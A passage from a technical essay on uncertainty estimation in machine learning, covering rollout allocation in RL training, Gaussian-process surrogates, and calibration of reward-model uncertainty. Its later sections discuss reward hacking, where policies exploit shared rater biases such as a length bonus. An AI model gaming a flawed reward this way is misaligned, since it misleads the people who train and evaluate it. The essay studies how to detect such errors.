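| Equal | 18.3% | 15.9% |
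| More rollouts for prompts with low accuracy | 24.6% | 19.1% |
| More rollouts for prompts with low answer variance | 25.8% | 21.1% |
| VIP with ridge regression | 29.9% | 24.9% |
| VIP with a Gaussian process | 30.6% | 26.5% |

Replacing the Gaussian process with ridge regression lowered the score on each test by less than one problem. VIP allocates rollouts using only the predicted mean, so any real difference must come from more accurate predictions of the mean, though Nguyen and colleagues take it as a sign that calibrated uncertainty improves the allocation. In a separate comparison over 55 training steps, the Gaussian process predicted success rates more accurately than ridge regression or a moving average.

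The method in the third row of the table gives more rollouts to prompts with low answer variance, which is roughly the opposite of VIP's rule, yet it also did much better than equal allocation. Either several kinds of unequal allocation help in this setting, or the equal-allocation run was unusually poor.

### What the posterior variance would add

VIP's update has no noise term, so it treats a success rate from a few rollouts as exact. A prompt with a true success rate of 75% has a 42% chance of getting three out of three rollouts correct. If VIP caps the observed rate at 99%, that result raises the prediction for a similar prompt with a covariance of 0.8 from 50% to 98%, and the similar prompt will get few rollouts.

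Giving each latent observation a noise variance of about 1/(n p(1 − p)) would reduce this problem. The geometry problem had 6 correct attempts out of 8, so its noise variance would be 0.67. With a prior variance of 1, its estimated success rate would drop from 75% to 66%, and the similar problem's would drop from 71% to 63%. More rollouts would reduce the noise and move the estimates closer to the observed rate.

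VIP also discards the posterior covariance after each batch and starts again from the original kernel matrix. A version that kept the covariance could add variance at every step, because old results become less reliable as the policy changes. It could then average p(1 − p) over the posterior instead of calculating it from the best estimate. Suppose two prompts have predicted success rates of 50% and 95% and share 18 rollouts. VIP's rule gives them 12 and 6. If both latent values have a posterior variance of 1, averaging changes the split to 11 and 7, because the second prompt might be harder than predicted.

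That is a small change for one batch. The variance would be more useful for choosing which prompts get a few trial rollouts before the system allocates the rest of its budget.

### Allocating after a few trial rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Spend Rollouts*, use trial rollouts in a method called HORA. It has no kernel and treats each prompt separately. It generates 8 rollouts for every prompt, then divides the remaining budget, which averages 24 per prompt. Starting from a uniform prior, c correct rollouts out of 8 give the success probability P a Beta(1 + c, 9 − c) posterior. HORA gives each further rollout to the prompt with the largest value of

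E[P(1 − P)^ℓ],

where ℓ is the number of extra rollouts the prompt already has. This is the probability that the next extra rollout will be the first correct one among them. For a batch of three prompts, the rule gives:

| Correct trial rollouts | Posterior mean of P | Extra rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 10% | 57 |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 11 |
| 8 of 8 | 90% | 4 |

The unsolved prompt gets most of the budget because its posterior still allows a reasonable chance of success. It would get nothing if the allocation used the observed success rate of zero instead. VIP would also give it very few rollouts, because a prompt with p near zero contributes little gradient variance. VIP allocates rollouts to reduce gradient noise, while HORA allocates them to find correct solutions to hard problems, at the risk of spending 57 rollouts on a problem the model can't solve.

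With the same number of rollouts, HORA solved about as many problems as equal allocation on the first attempt, and more when the model had many attempts. The largest gain was 13.3 points on AIME 2025 with 1,024 attempts per problem. Wang and colleagues also tried five priors that learned to predict difficulty from the prompt, but the uniform prior did about as well. A forecast based on other prompts may therefore add little once a system has eight results for a prompt. A kernel should help most when each prompt gets only a few rollouts.

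Other methods also update their allocation as results arrive. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) generates a few rollouts at a time, then decides whether to complete the group, abandon the prompt or keep sampling. It points out that choosing prompts from a forecast alone saves rollouts, but the forecast may be wrong. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) tries each pairing of a problem and a suggested strategy twice, then gives more rollouts to the pairings most likely to produce both successes and failures.

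*Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) carries over each prompt's results from earlier passes through the data and uses both the posterior mean and variance to allocate rollouts. It warns that using uncertainty alone can give too many rollouts to prompts that are too easy or too hard.

### A kernel for neural networks

In evolutionary search, a surrogate is a model that predicts fitness using little compute. The search generates many candidates, scores most of them with the surrogate and runs the full evaluation only on the promising ones.

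This is difficult when the candidates are neural networks of different shapes, because they have no common list of numbers for a model to take as input. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2018), in *Data-efficient Neuroevolution with Kernel-Based Surrogate Models*, point out that a Gaussian process only needs a measure of how similar two candidates are. They took one from NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation. NEAT numbers every new connection when it first appears, so it can quickly find the connections that two networks inherited from a common ancestor. The distance and kernel are

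δ(x, x′) = c₁G + c₂W

k(x, x′) = η exp(−δ(x, x′)² / 2ℓ),

where G is the number of connections that only one of the networks has, and W is the average difference in weight between the connections they share. With all the constants set to 1, two networks of the same shape with W = 0.5 have a covariance of 0.88. If one of them also has an extra connection, the covariance falls to 0.32.

Not every distance produces a valid kernel in this way. Take a network, two copies that each have a different extra connection, and a fourth copy that has both. If all shared weights are equal and the constants are 1, the formula gives

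Var(r(neither) + r(both) − r(first) − r(second)) = −0.31,

and a variance can't be negative. The noise variance that Gaier and colleagues add to the diagonal of the kernel matrix can hide the problem, and using δ instead of δ² would fix this example. A rough kernel can still rank candidates usefully, but its variances need checking.

The search evaluates an initial population and fits the Gaussian process to the results. NEAT then breeds four generations, using the optimism rule's upper confidence bound, m(x) + κs(x), in place of fitness. Finally, the search fully evaluates the best network from each of four species (groups of similar networks) and refits the model. It keeps only the 512 most recent results, which limits computation and removes networks that no longer resemble the population.

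On a task where a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it, the median run of the surrogate version needed 1,664 evaluations, compared with 9,488 for ordinary NEAT. On a running robot whose smallest network had 108 weights, the surrogate version took 1,136 evaluations to match what NEAT achieved in 4,096. These counts exclude the computation for the surrogate, so the total time falls only if evaluations are slow enough. The experiments didn't compare the upper confidence bound with the predicted mean alone, so they don't show how much of the reduction in evaluations came from using the uncertainty.

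The surrogate can mislead the search because each new connection adds a dimension to the space of possible networks. The population can move away from evaluated networks faster than new results arrive, and a bonus for unfamiliar networks may speed this up. Gaier and colleagues therefore put evaluated networks back into the breeding population after every update. If 128 new results show no improvement, the search stops relying on the surrogate and evaluates the entire population.

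### How long to trust a surrogate

CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary method for problems with a fixed number of continuous parameters, draws each generation of candidates from a multivariate normal distribution. It ranks them by fitness, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. Because the update uses only the ranking, a surrogate that overestimates every candidate's fitness by the same amount does not affect the update.

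Repický, Bajer and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Generation-Based Evolution Control for Gaussian Process Surrogate Models*, studied a version that alternates between full evaluations and a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel. After one fully evaluated generation, the Gaussian process alone scores the next one or more generations. They tried fixed periods of one and five generations, and an adaptive period that shortens when the Gaussian process ranks many pairs of candidates in the wrong order.

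The table gives average ranks among six methods on 24 test functions, where lower is better.

| Method | 10 settings, smaller budget | 10 settings, larger budget | 20 settings, smaller budget | 20 settings, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 4.67 | 3.83 | 4.58 | 4.42 |
| Surrogate for one generation | 3.69 | 3.92 | 3.54 | 3.27 |
| Surrogate for five generations | 4.25 | 4.42 | 4.23 | 4.52 |
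| Adaptive period | 2.27 | 2.40 | 2.33 | 2.23 |

Using the surrogate for five generations worked better than using no surrogate at the smaller budget, but slightly worse at the larger one. A rough model is enough to find the right region, but near the optimum the candidates differ so little that small errors change their ranking. Pitra, Koza and colleagues (2022), in *Landscape Analysis for Surrogate Models in the Evolutionary Black-Box Context*, also note that a surrogate's performance can change during a run as the search reaches regions where the fitness function has a different shape.

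The adaptive version had the best ranks in the table, but Repický and colleagues describe its improvement over the one-generation surrogate as minor. They also chose its settings using half of the test functions, so its results are probably better than they would be on new problems. Like VIP, these methods use the Gaussian process's estimates and ignore its variance. The adaptive version measures the surrogate's actual errors, so it can detect when the surrogate is wrong even though its variance is low.

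The test functions had no noise. If 12 equally good candidates were each evaluated once with a noise standard deviation of 1, the highest score would be 1.6 too high on average. A noise term in the Gaussian process or repeated evaluations would reduce this error. Noise would also change the order of the measured scores, so even a perfect surrogate would seem to make ranking mistakes. The adaptive rule would then stop using the surrogate too soon, unless it allowed for the number of mistakes that noise alone would cause.

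### Exploring lines of reasoning

A language model can also explore several lines of reasoning while it answers a question. In an appendix to *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe SearchLLM, which builds a tree of partial solutions. The paper's main method changes how the model is trained and doesn't use a Gaussian process. At each stage, SearchLLM extends the partial solutions x with the highest values of

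r(x) + λ√(φ(x)A⁻¹φ(x)ᵀ + σ²), with A = ΦᵀΦ/σ² + αI.

Here r(x) is the score from a reward model, φ(x) is an embedding, and Φ holds the embeddings of the partial solutions that the search has already extended. The first term under the root is the posterior variance from Bayesian regression on an embedding, so the bonus favors different approaches over rewordings of the same one.

Including the noise variance σ² weakens this effect. Suppose a familiar step has a posterior variance of 0.04 and an unfamiliar one has a variance of 1. Their standard deviations differ by 0.8, but adding σ² = 1 to both variances reduces the difference to 0.39. The formula also treats every extended step as if the search had measured its true reward, but extending a step doesn't reveal whether it was correct. The variance therefore reflects only which steps the search has extended.

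Self-consistency is a simpler alternative that samples several complete answers and takes the most common one. Li and colleagues used ten answers per question.

| Benchmark | Single answer | Self-consistency | SearchLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 87.4% | 83.0% |
| MATH | 72.8% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| MATH500 | 74.6% | 84.4% | 80.0% |
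| Minerva Math | 36.4% | 41.9% | 47.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 40.4% | 52.1% | 49.3% |
| s1K evaluation set | 34.6% | 46.1% | 44.6% |

SearchLLM beat self-consistency on four of the eight benchmarks, though its lead on each AIME test was only two problems. Li and colleagues conclude that it falls short of self-consistency, which they attribute to the difficulty of training a reward model that can judge individual steps. Their reward models had at most 3 billion parameters. The effect of the uncertainty bonus can't be separated from that of the tree search without running the same search with λ = 0.

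## Testing whether the uncertainty can be trusted

Penalties, routing rules and acquisition rules all depend on a reward model's uncertainty being higher where its estimate is more wrong. The posterior formulas don't guarantee this, because they are derived on the assumption that the kernel and the noise model are correct. Testing whether it holds requires labels held out from training.

### Four tests

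A model's 95% intervals should contain the truth about 95% of the time. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) measures this coverage on new inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Training inputs are unsuitable for this test because, when the data have no noise, a Gaussian process passes exactly through every observed value and its coverage there is always 100%.

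Nobody observes the true reward, so the practical test is whether the next score falls inside an interval that allows for noise. This makes errors in the reward variance harder to detect. After one rating of summary A in the earlier example, the reward has a variance of 0.2 and the noise a variance of 0.25. If a model wrongly halved the reward variance to 0.1, its 95% intervals would contain the true reward only 83% of the time, but they would still contain 92% of new scores because most of the spread in the scores is noise.

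For comparisons, the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups predictions into bins by their stated probability and computes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |f_b − p_b|,

where n_b of the n predictions are in bin b, p_b is their average stated probability and f_b is the observed frequency. If a model gives 100 pairs an 80% chance and is right about 70 of them, that bin has a gap of 10 percentage points.

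Another test sets aside the least certain predictions and measures accuracy on the rest. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' conversations with chatbots, discarded the pairs whose two scores were close. Accuracy was 87% on the remaining pairs, about half of the total. A small gap between scores can reflect noise as well as a lack of data, so this test doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

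The last test is whether uncertainty rises with error as a policy moves away from the training data. Zhang and colleagues checked this for AdvPO with a gold reward model.

### Calibrated but unable to rank errors

Suppose a model compares 1,000 pairs of answers, gives its preferred answer a 70% chance of being better in each pair, and is right 700 times. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But it is right on 90% of the 500 cooking pairs and only 50% of the 500 tax-law pairs. Every prediction has the same confidence, so the model has no least certain half to set aside. A model that gave 90% to the cooking pairs and 50% to the tax-law pairs would also have an ECE of zero, but setting aside its least certain half would raise accuracy from 70% to 90%.

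Overall coverage can hide the same problem. If 95% intervals contain the truth for all 900 ordinary responses but only half of 100 strange ones, overall coverage is exactly 95%. Coverage would fall to 50% if a policy learned to produce only strange responses.

Gleave and Irving (2022) found a similar pattern in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned several copies of one language model on people's comparisons of summaries, giving each copy a different random final layer and a different sample of the data. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated. To measure the ensemble's errors, they trained an "oracle" model on all the human labels and used it to label data for new ensembles, so that the correct probability for every pair was known. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at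 0.36 with 42 members.

They think this explains why choosing what to label by ensemble variance did no better than choosing at random. They suspect the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately work better, which supports this explanation.

In *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), ten reward models trained with the same settings on the same comparisons gave very different scores to the same answer to a question about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be harmless, since comparisons don't determine the overall level of a model's scores.

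Later results are more encouraging. Xu and colleagues' spectral-normalised Gaussian process made more mistakes on pairs where it was more uncertain, and it was more uncertain on two outside benchmarks than on data like its training set. The p-values for the link between uncertainty and mistakes were below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶, but they are this small partly because the benchmarks contain thousands of pairs. If each pair counts as one observation, the p-values correspond to correlations of only about 0.2. This figure isn't directly comparable with Gleave and Irving's 0.36, because whether a single prediction is right is partly luck.

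### RewardUQ

Most earlier studies tested one kind of uncertainty in one application. *RewardUQ* compares four in a common framework.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Small-network ensemble | Disagreement among 20 small networks that share an embedding | Only the small networks |
| Adapter ensemble | Disagreement among 8 adapted copies of the language model | Adapters in all layers |
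| Dropout | Variation when random parts of the network are switched off | The language model itself |
| Bayesian linear head | Posterior over the weights of the last layer | Only the last layer |

The Bayesian linear head is equivalent to a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, apart from the Laplace approximation it needs for comparisons.

The team tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. They also trained the models on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested all the models on RewardBench. Some models started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others from Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

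*RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The confident-true rate CT is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate CF is the share on which it is confident and wrong. With W as the overall accuracy, the ranking score is

CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W).

In *RewardUQ*, the Bayesian linear head scored best in most settings, but the small-network ensemble beat it on UltraFeedback. Model size and the starting model made the most difference. The two methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from a general model. With a general model, they did worse than the two methods that train the language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to their overconfidence.

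The ranking score is a questionable measure of uncertainty. Suppose a model is right about 80% of pairs, with CT = 40% and CF = 4%. Its confident predictions are right 91% of the time, and it scores 0.37. A model with the same accuracy but no uncertainty is confident about every pair, so CT = 80% and CF = 20%, and it scores higher, at 0.40. At 90% accuracy, a model with no uncertainty would score 0.62, so a better starting model can raise the score through accuracy alone. The detailed results show both higher accuracy and more confident correct predictions, but they don't separate the two effects.

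The interval widths are also hard to compare. The small-network ensemble and dropout use two standard deviations on each side, while the Bayesian head uses half a standard deviation. The Bayesian head also omits the weights p(1 − p) from its Laplace approximation to save computation. These weights are at most 0.25, so omitting them treats each comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. The head's good ranking therefore shows that its intervals are useful for sorting predictions, but not that they have the right width.

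### Bounds that ignore covariance

To get an upper bound on the probability that a beats b, *RewardUQ* combines the top of a's interval with the bottom of b's:

upper bound = σ(upper(a) − lower(b)).

The upper bound on the probability that one summary beats another combines the top of the first summary's reward interval with the bottom of the second's, and the lower bound uses the opposite ends. This method ignores the covariance between the two rewards. After a million comparisons of the near-identical summaries A and B, each reward still has a variance of 0.9, although the gap between them is known almost exactly. If the gap is 0.5, the better summary has a 62% probability of winning. Intervals of one standard deviation would give bounds of 20% and 92%, and the pair would never count as confident.

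*RewardUQ* reports small errors for these bounds, below 1 percentage point for the two models it examines most closely. However, this measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error. The Bayesian linear head could give better bounds with little extra computation, because its posterior already determines the variance of the gap.

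### When the kernel is wrong

With a fixed kernel, the variance doesn't depend on the scores, and fitting the length scale to the scores doesn't always make the intervals wide enough. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, studied a close approximation to the squared-exponential kernel with a length scale fitted by marginal likelihood. They found that for a large class of functions less smooth than the kernel implies, the probability that the model's 95% region contains the true function tends to zero as data accumulate.

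The region shrinks faster than the error does. Widening it by a constant times log n restores coverage for a broad class of functions, but the theorem doesn't give a practical value for the constant.

A length scale that is too short is safer than one that is too long. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) proves that its error bounds for the squared-exponential kernel remain valid if the length scale is too short, but the guarantee doesn't extend to one that is too long. A short length scale does widen the intervals, however, and therefore requires more labels.

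Averaging over several length scales, instead of choosing one, includes the differences between their predictions in the variance. In the earlier example, the length scale determined how much we could learn about limerick C from a score for summary A. Suppose the original length scale and one twice as long are equally plausible. The variance for C after averaging is 0.90 if A scores 1, but rises to 1.18 if A scores 3 because the two predictions for C are further apart.

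In Ober and colleagues' experiments, averaging over the network's weights by sampling them greatly reduced overconfidence in deep kernels. But averaging is not a complete solution, since Hadji and Szábo's positive result requires the same log n widening for the averaged version as for the fitted one.

No length scale can fix an embedding that places very different responses together. In the earlier example, "take two tablets a day" and "take ten tablets a day" had a covariance of 0.99. If a rater gives the first a score of 1, with the usual noise variance of 0.25, the model estimates the second at 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.46. If the true reward of the dangerous advice is −3, the estimate is off by eight standard deviations. Testing pairs that differ by a word or two but clearly differ in quality is an easy way to look for this problem.

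### Rewards that change

A Gaussian process normally treats a year-old label as being as informative as a new one. If people's tastes change, its variance will be too small. One remedy is to multiply the kernel by exp(−|t − t′|/T), where t and t′ are the times of two labels and T controls how quickly old labels become less informative. If this factor is 0.5, an old score for summary A reduces the variance of A's current reward only to 0.8, while a new score reduces it to 0.2. Estimating T requires labels for the same responses at different times.

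A rater's state can also change while they work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether such changes systematically distort labels and whether reward models learn the distortion.

Sometimes the policy itself changes the reward. A process reward model scores a partial solution by the probability that the policy will complete it correctly. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates its error after a change of policy into two parts:

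r(c) − q₂(c) = [r(c) − q₁(c)] + [q₁(c) − q₂(c)].

Here r(c) is the model's score for partial solution c, and q₁ and q₂ are the success probabilities under the old and new policies. If the old policy finishes a solution correctly 80% of the time and the new one 50% of the time, a perfect estimate for the old policy is 30 percentage points too high for the new one. The posterior variance covers only the first bracket. In the paper's experiments with a weaker policy, the scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems. A policy that improves during training would push the error in the opposite direction.

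### An error that every rater shares

Suppose every rater adds a bonus of 0.25 points for each hundred words, so that

y = r(x) + 0.25 L(x) + ε,

where L(x) is the length in hundreds of words. A padded answer of 400 words has a true reward of 0, but its scores average 1. The table shows what happens as more people rate it, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25.

| Ratings | Average estimate | Posterior standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
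|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 63 |

If every label includes a bonus that depends on the response's length, more labels make the model more certain of the wrong reward. Comparisons have the same problem, because the bonus cancels only when the two responses are equally long. Held-out labels don't reveal the error either, because they include the same bonus. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that some function of the uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be, and a shared bonus violates this assumption.

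Gleave and Irving describe an earlier team that collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries and found that its model had learned to copy the opening sentences. The team attributed this to raters who, under time pressure, treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

Length bias is harder to measure, because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that picking the longer response matches about 57% of people's choices in two large datasets. It also describes two corrections that reduced the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction tested on unfamiliar data raised the correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44 for one reward model and made no significant difference for two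 others.

Including the suspected bias in the model at least keeps the variance from becoming too small. Suppose the size of the bonus is unknown, with a prior standard deviation of 0.25 points per hundred words. For the 400-word answer, the bonus then has a prior variance of 1, the same as the reward's. Even with unlimited ratings, the variance of the reward falls only to 0.5, because the ratings determine only the sum of reward and bonus.

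*BA-DPO* (2026) uses a related method that estimates a separate bias for each annotator on an attribute the developer specifies. In its experiments, correcting for length did not change the bias on a second attribute.

### Recalibration and more reliable labels

If the intervals are too narrow on average, the simplest repair is to widen them all. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) describes a standard way to do this, called conformal prediction. The tester divides the absolute prediction error for each held-out score by its predicted standard deviation. With 99 held-out scores and a target of 90% coverage, the 90th smallest ratio becomes the multiplier q. If q is 3.2, the new interval is the estimate plus or minus 3.2 standard deviations, instead of the 1.64 for a normal distribution.

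This guarantees at least 90% coverage on average, though not for each response separately, even if the kernel is wrong. The held-out and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Policy training breaks this condition by changing the kind of responses that need scoring. Because every interval gets the same multiplier, the method also can't improve how well the uncertainties rank the errors. In a penalty of the form λs(x), the multiplier would have the same effect as a larger λ.

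Recalibration still works well for making stated uncertainty match observed outcomes. In tests on standard functions, Pion and Vazquez used leave-one-out errors to improve the calibration of fitted Gaussian processes without making their estimates less accurate. *WildReward* fitted a two-parameter sigmoid to half of a benchmark and got an expected calibration error (ECE) below 3% on the other half. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that even the best process reward models often overestimated the chance of success, and reduced the error with quantile regression.

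Training can also improve calibration. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench was 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter baseline and 5.2% for the best model of the same size, though the best model was also more accurate (91% versus 70%).

Shifted test data can reveal errors that a random held-out sample misses. RM-Bench includes pairs in which style favors the wrong answer. On its hard subset, Xu and colleagues' preference model was right only 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Sending the most uncertain 44% of all pairs to the stronger judge produced 94% of the improvement possible with that judge on the easy subset, but only 60% on the hard one. The model was therefore confident in many of its style-driven mistakes, and routing by uncertainty didn't catch them.

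Labels from a more reliable source can correct such mistakes, but only if the model treats them differently from the others. If an expert without the length bias gives the padded answer a score of 0 after 1,000 ordinary ratings, a model that treats all raters alike lowers its estimate only from 0.9998 to 0.9988. In the model with an unknown length bonus and unlimited ordinary ratings, the same score lowers both the estimate and the variance from 0.5 to 0.17. The expert score also improves the estimate of the bonus for every other answer.

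A few expert scores can be enough to detect a bias. Suppose ten answers have lengths with a standard deviation of 200 words, and each has many ordinary ratings and one expert score with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Regressing the difference between ordinary and expert scores on length would estimate the bonus of 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.08. The ten answers should be a random sample, so that confident mistakes can show up among them. Someone also has to think of checking for length.
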